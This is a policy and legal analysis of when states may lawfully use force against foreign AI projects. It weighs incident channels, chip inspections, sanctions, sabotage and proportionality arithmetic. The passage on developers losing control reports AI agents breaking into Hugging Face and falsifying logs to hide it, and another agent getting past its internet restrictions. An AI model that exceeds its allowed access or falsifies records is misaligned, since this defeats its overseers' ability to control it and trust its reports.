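US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

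Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, which is similar but vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major.

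None of this limits what either country may build. Even if a human is involved in every military decision, that person could order an AI system to attack a power grid. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, who thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says talks could still help both governments understand the risks.

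Under the necessity test, a state is not excused from making a one-hour call just because it expects little from it. If the American or Chinese government bombed the other's data centre without first using the channel, it would struggle to explain why it hadn't used it, even if the channel had no permanent staff. Other countries are not part of the arrangement and would have to rely on their embassies.

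### Promises about how a system will be used

If a state mainly fears that a rival will use a powerful AI system against it, negotiation could aim at reassurance instead of a halt to the project. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might convince adversaries that it would not use such a system to threaten their survival. They propose this as a way to reduce the risk of preventive war and think it should be compared with the alternatives.

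Such promises are hard to believe for two reasons. First, AI might change the balance of power so much that whatever restrains the United States today would no longer matter. A public promise works partly because breaking it damages a country's reputation, but a government that expected to dominate everyone might care little about that damage. Second, even a sincere president cannot guarantee the next one's intentions, and unusual power might change the president's own.

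The United States could reassure rivals through measures ranging from public commitments, which a president could make immediately, to actions that would make it difficult or impossible to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest regard some of the technical mechanisms as speculative. They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that is uncertain, as a real one would be. A government that doubts whether dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it and whether the United States would abuse it needs much less reassurance to decide against war.

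Fear of dominance does not give a state the right of self-defence, so a credible promise not to attack is mainly relevant to governments that have no lawful case for force anyway. It might still end the emergency for a state that faced an actual threat, but it would do nothing about a system that its own developers could not control.

### Inspecting chips

An inspector would first have to find the chips. The MIRI drafters think a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is easy to locate, and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. To find the chips, a state could combine chip sales records, satellite pictures, electricity use and information from employees.

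Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips are doing. The draft treaty lists several methods, including tamper-evident cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning some of the operator's declared work to check that the results match. Network traffic is a useful clue because, with 2025 methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would let a company serve its customers but make it very hard to train new models.

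Monitoring is more promising against training than against use. The drafters say it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous, and they do not know how hard the latter would be. A threatened state would usually worry more about a finished system, because it could attack.

The technology is also immature. Monitoring devices built into the chips probably have security flaws that an owner could exploit, so for now the drafters would rely on inspectors who stay on site, or would have the chips switched off. A shutdown is crude, but in an emergency a government could use it to prove its innocence without revealing anything about its software, because foreign inspectors could confirm that the data centre was off.

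Continuous inspection of private businesses is normal in other industries; American regulators, for example, keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But that arrangement took law, money and trained staff, and a state would have little chance of setting up a comparable one for AI between discovering a threat and the attack. The draft suggests that even a gradual version might begin with ten days to declare and centralise the largest data centres and another thirty for the next tier. In late 2026, a threatened state could realistically get only an ad hoc visit by agreement.

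### Whether a government could block inspection of itself

The draft treaty would create faster inspections, at least on paper. Under Article X, a state may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the Executive Council agrees, the host government must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, other states may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

A state that waited for clarification under Article XI and then got immediate approval from the Council would have inspectors on site about six days after its complaint. It could also request an inspection at once, and would then wait a day plus however long the Council took to decide. The draft sets no deadline for that decision.

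A suspect could also stop the process in the Council. Inspections need the consensus of its members, initially the United States and China, and the draft has no rule that a member must stand aside when its own territory is in question. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's.

The drafters modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention deals better with the problem of vetoes. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. Copying these rules would remove the veto, though Washington and Beijing might then refuse to sign. The Convention's stronger rule is also largely untested, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

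The veto would matter less at sites that the treaty already monitored, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> calculations. The veto would mainly protect undeclared sites, which challenge inspections are meant to reach.

A state whose inspection request was blocked could show that inspection was unavailable to it, which would support its claim of necessity. The blocked request would not show that the site was dangerous, because governments also refuse inspections to protect military secrets, and the draft accepts that sensitive sites may need less intrusive monitoring.

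### Export controls and sanctions

A state can also try to cut off a project's access to chips or money. These measures usually raise fewer legal problems than force. In the *Nicaragua* case, the ICJ declined to treat American economic pressure on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, although it found that the trade embargo broke a treaty between the two countries.

The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese companies had been getting computing power without importing hardware by renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

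Some evidence suggests that controls have held back Chinese chip-making. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC China was "probably many years behind" in chips, though he was defending the policy. He also said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it is still allowed to buy, because it was developing its own. If the MIRI drafters are right that China lags by six months in AI models, a country can be years behind in chip manufacturing and only months behind in models.

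Enforcement is imperfect too. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, mentions a government investigation into possible chip smuggling.

Under the necessity test, the main problem with export controls is that they work slowly. They restrict future chip purchases, but chips already installed keep working. AI chips last a few years, so a ban could gradually reduce a project's computing power, but it would not stop a training run that ends next month. Export controls are therefore a realistic alternative to force for a state that fears a project in its early stages, when the case for force is weakest.

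Few countries can use means short of force against an AI project. By one estimate, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. The United States has great influence over both. Under the Chatham House principles, the alternatives to force depend on the threatened state's resources, so a court would expect more of the United States than of a country with no part in the supply chain. China has leverage through its exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics. It suspended a ban on selling them to the United States, but the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that the suspension was due to expire in late November.

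### The Security Council

The Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council demanded withdrawal the same day, imposed sanctions four days later and authorised force at the end of November. In October 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after that country's first nuclear test. These examples suggest that a state that can wait a week has time to ask the Council to act before using force itself.

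Getting a Security Council resolution is easier than stopping the programme. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017 despite repeated new sanctions. A government that believed superintelligence would make it invulnerable might accept similar isolation. The Council could still order inspections, a shutdown or military action.

None of this is available against a project in a permanent member's territory, because that member can veto it. The General Assembly can hold an emergency session within 24 hours, but it can only recommend measures. A threatened state may still gain something from presenting its evidence. In October 1962 the United States showed the Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and three days later the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. Private bargaining mattered more than the photographs, but it took place because President Kennedy had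 not chosen the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted. The naval blockade he imposed instead was legally doubtful.

A state does not have to wait for a Security Council vote if a veto is certain and the attack is hours away. If it has several days, an appeal to the Council is worth making even if only for the record, because a state that never made one could face the ICJ's response to Uganda that other means were available.

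### Covert disruption and defence at home

A state might secretly slow or spoil a project's work without causing enough damage to count as force. A state otherwise entitled to bomb the facility would have to consider such operations first, even where they would normally break other rules.

It is hard to know how well sabotage works, because successful operations may stay secret. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Many lawyers would call it force because it physically destroyed machines. Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium, which suggests that the sabotage delayed its programme but did not change its aims.

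Covert disruption also needs early preparation, because an intelligence service without access to a project is unlikely to gain it in the last few days. Interference could make a dangerous system less predictable. It could also undermine the incident channel, because developers whose model began to behave strangely would not know whether the cause was an accident or foreign sabotage, and their government might hesitate to send a warning.

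The threatened state can also protect itself by disconnecting vulnerable equipment from outside networks, repairing software flaws and arranging backup power. Bessent preferred to defend against dangerous Chinese models by keeping American laboratories ahead. That may help defend computer systems, but unlike disconnecting a water pump from the internet, it also gives China a reason to hurry.

### When a private company runs the project

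If a company is responsible for the danger, its own government may be able to remove the danger. A data centre depends on electricity and staff, and police can enter it. Almost any working government is physically able to shut down one building.

The legal power to close a data centre is less certain. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. About eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. An American president who closed a data centre might meet the same objection, although an eight-week closure would be long enough to deal with many emergencies. Chinese regulators face fewer obstacles. In November 2020 they halted the sale of shares in Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin.

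A bigger weakness is that governments may not know what their companies are doing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each need a system requiring companies to report serious incidents before the new channel could work properly. They would then have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to pass on. MIRI's draft would likewise have each member create an agency to police its researchers and pass any laws needed.

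The host government may also be unwilling to act. At Shenzhen, Trump spoke against "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said in an interview that both he and Xi wanted regulations. A government can oppose regulation in general and still switch off a system that is about to attack another country, so the threatened state has to ask. The unable-or-unwilling condition, where lawyers accept it at all, presupposes that the host government has had a chance to act.

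Some threatened governments might not believe that a company is separate from its state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers, when discussing Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Later events gave some grounds for this suspicion, since the American military has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But the belief is dangerous under the necessity test, because a state that assumes another government is behind everything that country's companies do will not ask that government for help.

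### When developers lose control

A government has little reason to protect a system that its own developers can no longer control. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government warned about an accident gets information it would want, while a government warned about an attack it is planning learns only that its plan is no longer secret.

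The incidents at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, show why an outside warning could help. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Another government that had traced the attack sooner could have warned OpenAI or the American authorities.

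In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

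These pauses show that a developer under no foreign threat may stop when it sees evidence of danger. But relying on this has limits. The pauses came only after incidents and covered only part of OpenAI's work, and the company released its most powerful model yet in early September, between the two pauses. A developer that noticed nothing wrong, or feared losing to a competitor, would have less reason to stop.

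#### A model of racing and pausing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study when states would pause. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If the superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states lose *C*, which can be far greater than 1. They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent.

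For a simplified calculation with these numbers, suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and one state would certainly win by racing and certainly lose by pausing. If its rival pauses, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* and pausing is worth nothing. The state does better to pause once *C* is greater than about 5.7, meaning it regards a catastrophe as nearly six times as bad as victory is good.

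But if the rival races, a state that pauses gives up its chance of winning and still faces a 15 per cent risk, because the rival's system could escape control. Racing is then better however large *C* is. In the full model, winning is never so certain, and a state with a comfortable lead may choose to pause even while its rival races.

In the model's middle range, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will cheat. A warning backed by evidence and followed by inspections would help most in this range. When the two states are nearly level and neither fears a catastrophe very much, both race. A warning might then make things worse by revealing how far a project had got. Roussel and colleagues mention earlier work which found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can increase the danger.

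The model supports trying a warning first only if both governments think losing control would be terrible. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is spreading, but their evidence is largely expert statements and opinion polls, and a government may not share its population's worry. They also study a general halt to superintelligence development, which is a much bigger step for a state than switching off one system that has already gone wrong.

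### The argument that nothing else would work

Someone defending an immediate strike would probably argue first that model weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 13 minutes. Under the draft treaty, the accused government would have 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint. Searching vehicles that leave the site would not prevent this, because the file could be sent by cable.

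Secrecy and speed strengthen the argument that peaceful means would fail. A state might learn of a project only when it was nearly finished, or never find the smaller sites that supported it. If AI systems began to improve their own successors, the danger might grow faster than any council could meet. Export controls would take years to work, and inspectors cannot yet reliably tell what a finished system is doing. If the state complained, the attacker would learn which site had been found and could empty it. On these facts no alternative is likely to work, and the necessity test does not require a state to try one that would only help the attacker escape.

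The bombing also has to work. The studies of strikes on nuclear programmes found mostly modest delays, even though a reactor cannot be copied in 13 minutes. If an AI system can be copied that quickly, a careful developer will have made copies long before anyone complained, so a surprise attack would gain very little. A system that can act faster than diplomats can respond might also move itself to another site between the first radar warning and the first explosion.

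If an offer of joint inspection has a one-in-three chance of ending the danger, and a strike has a one-in-five chance because copies of the model may exist elsewhere, a government that bombs has chosen the worse option. A state can justify skipping the alternatives only if it has strong evidence that the weights are still in one place, or that only one place has the chips to run them. It would also need to explain why its spies could learn that much about the project but could not find a quieter way to interfere with it.

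### One data centre under three sets of facts

Suppose country A has convincing evidence that the armed forces of country B intend to use an AI system to destroy equipment across A's electricity grid. A expects thousands of deaths. A private company in B runs the system in a large data centre that A's air force can reach.

If the system is still in training and will not be ready for six weeks, and A has told nobody what it knows, a strike would fail the necessity test. A complaint would take a day, and B's civilian leaders may not know what their generals are planning. A could use the remaining weeks to seek inspections, go to the Security Council and protect its grid. The company has probably already saved copies of the partly trained weights, so A has little reason to fear that a complaint would prompt it to do so. The strike would also be preventive, since no attack is imminent.

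Suppose the system is finished and the attack is due tomorrow night. A has shown B its evidence, but B has denied everything and refused to admit inspectors, so A has no peaceful alternatives left. The company also runs the system at four other sites, in three countries, and B's armed forces can launch the attack from any of them. Bombing one data centre might delay the attack by an hour, but the strike would still fail the test because it would kill people without protecting anyone in A. To pass, A would have to show that it could disable all five sites, and it would need a separate justification for using force in each of the other countries.

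In the final case, the attack is still due tomorrow and B still refuses, but only this data centre has enough chips to run the system. B would need at least three weeks to gather the chips elsewhere, and A's engineers need ten days to disconnect the vulnerable parts of the grid. A cyber operation to interrupt the system has already failed. The strike passes the necessity test because nothing else can stop the attack by tomorrow and the delay would be long enough for A to make itself safe.

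A would still have to apply the same reasoning when choosing its target. If cutting the site's power supply and disabling its generators would keep the system offline for ten days, A does not need to destroy the halls full of chips. If B's president calls off B's attack while A's aircraft are in the air, and A can confirm this, the pilots must turn back.

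## How much force an uncertain catastrophe would justify

In the last example, country A knew what was coming and could stop it by shutting down one building. A real government would probably know far less. It might believe there was a small chance that a foreign AI system would kill hundreds of millions of people, but have no reliable way to estimate that chance. It might also have to choose between bombing one site and bombing fifty.

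Lawyers developed the two limbs of proportionality (no more force than needed, and no excessive damage) for attacks that had happened or were plainly about to happen. Both are much harder to apply when the possible harm is enormous and its probability is a guess.

### From seizing chips to replacing a government

In *Unsatisfying Wars*, Blum and Luban (2014) roughly rank the aims a defending state might have: driving the attacker back, deterring future attacks, forcing a surrender, conquering and disarming the enemy, and replacing its government. Pursuing each successive aim leaves the defender safer but inflicts more violence. They also divide the risk an enemy poses into its capacity and its will to attack. An AI project's chips, buildings and engineers are part of its owner's capacity, while replacing the government is aimed mainly at its will.

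Seizing chips is the least destructive option. A state that intercepted a shipment would have to show that the chips were going to the dangerous project and that the project could not continue without them. A warship generally needs the flag state's permission to board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped the *So San*, which was carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, and the United States then let the ship go because it had no legal authority to keep the missiles. A valid claim of self-defence would give a state that authority, but a purchase of chips is weak evidence that an attack is imminent.

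A state would have to send troops into another country to seize chips that are already installed. This might kill fewer people than a bomb, and the soldiers could check what the machines were running before destroying anything. But it might also lead to a battle with the host country's army.

A single strike on a data centre or its power supply would have to hit the source of the attack and gain enough time to matter. The state would not have to respond with the same kind of force. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, explains that a victim of a cyberattack may use conventional weapons if the attacker has too little digital infrastructure to hack. A data centre with excellent cyber defences would also be hard to hack, so missiles would not be excessive merely because the expected attack was a cyberattack.

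In a longer campaign, the state would have to justify every target and stop when the danger ended. Gill, in *Necessity and Proportionality ad bellum*, says that a threat does not normally justify force far from its source, or force that continues after it has served its purpose. Air defences are a difficult case because destroying a radar station does not itself stop an AI system, but pilots may be unable to reach the data centre safely while the radar works. Wilmshurst leaves open whether a state may use heavier weapons to reduce the risk to its own forces.

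Killing a project's engineers would be harder to justify than bombing its buildings. The state would have to show that the work depended on a few irreplaceable people. The Hoover Institution's estimate that there are only hundreds of elite AI engineers gives that claim some support. But much of what they know is also in their code or known to their competitors, and killing them would not stop a finished system. Most of them are civilians, so humanitarian law would usually forbid the attack even if it satisfied the law of self-defence.

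A threatened state could deprive a rival's project of its staff without force, by offering the engineers better jobs. The United States, Europe, Japan and Russia did something similar in the early 1990s, when they set up a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills abroad.

Replacing the government would satisfy the first limb only if the existing leaders were certain to rebuild the project and their successors were not. Nobody can show in advance that the second condition holds. A few lawyers think a state that starts a war exposes itself to complete defeat, including occupation and the removal of its government, but this would not apply to a state that had only built something dangerous. Blum and Luban argue that no state is entitled to reduce its risk to zero. On their view, a state must stop fighting once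 it can get a wary truce, even if the truce leaves it in some danger and the enemy's leaders in power.

### The dispersal dilemma

If a project has chips and weights at eight sites, bombing one would not avert the attack. Bombing all eight might, but the countries that host the sites could reasonably treat the bombings as a war.

If each of the eight strikes carries a separate 2 per cent risk of starting a wider war, the chance of completing them all without starting one is 0.98⁸, or about 85 per cent. The whole campaign therefore carries a risk of about 15 per cent, even if the eighth strike is no more provocative than the first.

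The dilemma may get worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI improves partly through better algorithms and better chips, which do not depend on a large cluster in a known place. As developers learn to train models across many sites, they may eventually not need huge data centres. Sabotage and strikes could then delay AI development but probably not stop it permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that projects may become very hard to hack, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. They worry that a state could wrongly believe its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, fire missiles at it and risk a nuclear war.

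*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments should prepare a treaty because AI chips will probably become harder to track the longer they wait. States can track the chips today because they are expensive and specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain. Someone who had given up on a treaty might conclude that governments should bomb now, while a few strikes could still be enough. But the legal case for force is weakest at this early stage, when strikes would be most effective, as it was for the strikes on nuclear programmes.

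O'Meara advises states that do not know the scale of a cyberattack to limit their first response until the full threat is clear, because others may later judge a larger response disproportionate. This is sensible for most attacks. But if the owners of an AI project can copy it within minutes, a small first strike would also warn them. The striking state therefore has a practical reason to begin with the largest operation it can justify.

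The first limb restricts force to what the defence needs, so it sets no fixed upper limit on the size of that operation. If it really takes fifty strikes to stop an attack, the first limb allows all fifty. Any upper limit has to come from the second limb.

### A worked illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the second limb applies when the expected harm is vast but unlikely. It is not a legal formula, and no court has used one like it.

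Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a foreign AI project will lead to an attack that kills 300 million people. That amounts to 3 million expected deaths. Bombing the project's main data centre would cut the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, because the project would probably recover. The strike would therefore avert 300,000 expected deaths.

The strike would also kill 200 people at once and carry a 2 per cent risk of a war that killed 10 million. That risk adds 200,000 expected deaths. The total of 200,200 is less than 300,000, so the strike passes.

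In general, a strike passes this test if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *D* + *q* × *W*. *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk the strike removes, and *H* is the number of people the catastrophe would kill. *D* is the number the strike kills immediately, *q* is the chance that it starts a war, and *W* is the number that war would kill. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

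| Case | Expected deaths averted | Expected deaths caused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 300,000 | 200,200 | Passes |
| Chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, not 1% | 150,000 | 200,200 | Fails |
| Risk of war is 3%, not 2% | 300,000 | 300,200 | Fails |
| War would kill 100 million, not 10 million | 300,000 | 2,000,200 | Fails |
| 8 billion lives at stake, 0.03% chance | 240,000 | 200,200 | Passes |
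| 8 billion lives at stake, 10% chance | 80,000,000 | 200,200 | Passes |

The number of people in the building hardly affects the result, which depends almost entirely on the small probabilities. No intelligence service could reliably tell a 2 per cent risk of war from a 3 per cent one.

If everyone alive is at stake, any chance of catastrophe above about 0.025 per cent is enough to make the strike proportionate. The MIRI drafters say many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. At that figure, the strike would easily be proportionate even if the government were certain it would start a war killing 10 million people.

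The calculation can also favour more force over less. Suppose the eight-site campaign would end the danger completely. It would avert all 3 million expected deaths from the original example, but its 15 per cent risk of a war that killed 10 million people would cause about 1.5 million expected deaths. The net gain is about 1.5 million lives, compared with about 100,000 for the single strike. A government that followed the arithmetic would choose the campaign and accept that risk of war.

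The legal wording leaves it unclear whether to multiply the harm by its probability. Wilmshurst's second limb refers to "the harm expected from the attack", which a government could read as the harm the attack would do if it happened. That would be the full 300 million deaths, and the test would be even weaker. The choice of reading matters little when an attack is almost certain, because the two figures are then nearly the same. In ordinary cases the imminence requirement prevents the problem, since a state may not strike on a 1 per cent chance.

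### Whether the second limb restrains anyone

The second limb does not permit unlimited force whenever someone raises the possibility of extinction, because the general risk from AI is the wrong number to use in the calculation. In a 2023 survey cited by the MIRI drafters, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. They were not estimating the danger from one company's data centre, or how much bombing it would reduce that danger.

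If a competitor is only six months behind, destroying the leading project may remove very little of the total risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and the strike removes one ten-thousandth of it. The strike would avert 80,000 expected deaths and fail the proportionality test. A government would therefore have to explain what it expected to happen after the strike, which is much harder than showing that superintelligence is dangerous.

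A strike might also increase the danger. Israel's attack on Osirak probably helped push Iraq into a secret weapons programme. A bombed AI developer might likewise move underground, abandon safety testing and work faster. If the strike in the example raised the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, expected deaths would rise by 300,000, not counting the risk of war, and the case for bombing would be even weaker if the catastrophe would kill more people.

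The second limb also matters when the target has nuclear weapons. If the wider war would kill 5 billion people, even a 2 per cent risk of it means 100 million expected deaths, more than the 80 million averted in the last row of the table. The limb can therefore forbid strikes on Russia or China while permitting the same strike on a country that cannot retaliate. That may be good advice, but it is an uncomfortable rule in a legal system that treats states as equals.

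Adding up deaths ignores moral differences between the people killed. In *Proportionate Defense*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan defines proportionality as requiring that the bad effects of a defensive act not be excessive in relation to the good. He distinguishes harm to people who have made themselves liable to defensive force from harm to everyone else. A general who orders an attack is in a different moral position from a cleaner at the data centre or a family killed in the war that follows, although the table counts all their deaths equally. "Excessive" also does not mean "greater", so a strike does not become lawful or unlawful exactly where the two totals are equal.

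### The case for acting on small odds

People argued over similar calculations before the AI debate. In 2004 Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, gave an example of preventive war, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004). An adversary has a 50 per cent chance of attacking once it has built up its forces, and the attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected cost is 50. The victim could spend 15 on stronger defences and reduce the expected cost of the attack to 20, for a total of 35. Striking now would cost 5 and remove the threat for good, so Posner concludes that the preventive war is "cost-justified".

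On Posner's numbers, a strike could be justified at a much lower probability of attack. The expected loss from doing nothing is 100 multiplied by that probability, so a strike that causes a loss of 5 is a smaller loss than doing nothing whenever the probability is above 5 per cent. His historical example is Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936, when France might have stopped Hitler with fairly small losses.

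His result is much easier to reach because he assumes that the strike always works and counts only what it costs the country that strikes, a cost he sets at 5. He leaves out harm to people in the country being bombed, although the second limb of proportionality requires a state to count it.

Posner's son Eric, a law professor, made a more careful version of the argument with Alan Sykes in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005). The paper models states' decisions to use force against "rogue" states and concludes that widening self-defence to include pre-emptive force may be proper under certain conditions. *The "Bush Doctrine"* adds that the UN Charter aims to drive international violence to zero even where force would prevent greater harm. If a superintelligence really were about to kill everyone, it would be terrible to forbid the only strike that could stop it.

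A government might also argue that its survival is at stake and that nobody can expect it to value foreign lives as highly as those of its own people. The ICJ gave this argument some support when it declined to rule out even the use of nuclear weapons in such a case. But if superintelligence threatens everyone, every state can claim to be fighting for its survival, including the one whose data centre would be bombed.

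Dipert (2006) takes the narrower position that preventive war would be morally justified in rare cases, and attributes most people's objections to the limits of what anyone can know beforehand. If he is right, better intelligence about foreign projects would make more strikes justifiable.

### Rules, mistakes and rivals

The main reply to all this is that a state that strikes also helps to set a rule for others. In *Preventive War* (2004), Luban judges possible rules by what would happen if states generally followed them. He rejects a general permission for preventive war because it would make wars too frequent and too routine, but accepts a limited exception for serious threats from rogue states. The exception does not cover threats to a country's standard of living, or threats whose gravity does not come from the target state's deliberate acts.

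Luban's exception would cover a rogue state building an AI system to attack its neighbours, but clearly not a foreign company's commercial lead in AI. Loss of control over a system is a less clear case, because nobody intends the disaster but somebody has deliberately taken the risk. The exception would also be an odd fit for the United States and China, which do most of the leading work on AI and would each deny being a rogue state.

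Exceptions like this are hard to keep narrow. Shue (2005), another philosopher, reads Luban's article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy. He asks whether that policy made the world safer or more dangerous for the United States.

#### Mistaken alarms

In 2002 President Bush said that America could not wait for proof that might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud", as quoted in The American Conservative's *The U.S. Should Reject Preventive War*. The worked illustration rests on the same reasoning, that a catastrophe that large seems to justify acting on incomplete evidence. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following year and found no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

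An earlier case is closer to a strike on a data centre, because the target, like a data centre, looked much the same from outside whatever it was producing. In August 1998, after terrorists bombed two American embassies in Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa factory, which had been making medicines for Sudan, a poor country. The United States claimed self-defence and said the factory was making an ingredient of the nerve gas VX. Much of its case rested on a soil sample, and it never publicly proved the claim, which many experts came to doubt.

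Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose there are 1,000 large AI projects and ten are preparing an attack. An intelligence service identifies nine of the ten and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the others, or about 50 projects. Roughly five out of six accusations are then false.

The economist John Quiggin gives another reason to distrust the numbers. In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (Crooked Timber, 2004), he argues that formal estimates tend to be too optimistic because they always leave things out and most surprises are unpleasant. The error is larger for poorly understood problems. He thinks the results of going to war are very unpredictable, whereas waiting a few months has only a few possible results. The threat grows or fades, and at worst the state has to fight later from a weaker position.

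Quiggin's argument applies well to bombing an AI project, since few people would have predicted in February 2026 that Amazon would still be unable to restore its Gulf data centres in September. It also applies to building a superintelligence, whose developers may also be overlooking unpleasant surprises. But waiting a few months would be much more dangerous if an AI system were rapidly improving itself, a case Quiggin was not writing about.

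#### Every rival's equal claim

If a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe lets the United States bomb a Chinese data centre, it also lets China bomb an American one. China could cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that American developers lose control of their systems. Quiggin argues more generally, in *Consequentialism for beginners* (Crooked Timber, 2004), that people who care about consequences should judge the rule against pre-emptive war as a whole, instead of weighing the harms and benefits of one attack at a time.

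The sociologist Kieran Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, relays a related objection, that the adversary probably reasons the same way and may strike first to prevent the strike it expects. Economists call this a Hobbesian trap. Baliga and Sjostrom distinguish it from a Thucydides trap, in which a state attacks because its opponent is becoming too powerful. Either trap can lead a government that wants only security to attack. AI could produce both at once, since each side may fear both the other's future system and a raid on its own.

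The 2 per cent risk of war in the illustration depends on surprising the other government. If that government had done the same calculation, it might have dispersed its chips, put missiles on alert or already attacked. A published rule that allowed strikes based on a small probability of catastrophe would encourage every government to prepare for a strike, so the risk of war would no longer be 2 per cent.

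MAIM relies on mutual fear to deter governments, but deterrence works only if a government can avoid attack by holding back. If a rival may bomb on a 1 per cent suspicion, a government that has stopped its project may be bombed anyway.

### A minimum probability

One possible fix is to ignore any catastrophe below a minimum probability, however many people it would kill. A government could then no longer justify a strike by multiplying a tiny chance by 8 billion lives. If the threshold required an attack to be more likely than not, every strike in the table would fail it.

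An essay published by the Carnegie Council gives some support to this idea. It argues that pre-emptive war is more legitimate than preventive war because there is usually better evidence that the adversary will attack, not because the two differ morally in principle. Such evidence is rare. The essay cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. A demanding minimum would therefore hardly ever allow a first strike.

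The obvious objection is that the cut-off is arbitrary. It would let a state act on a 51 per cent chance of losing a thousand people but not on a 49 per cent chance of losing 300 million. Governments would also be tempted to report whatever probability they needed. People check weather forecasts by comparing hundreds of them with what happened, but nobody can do that with a one-off forecast about a new technology.

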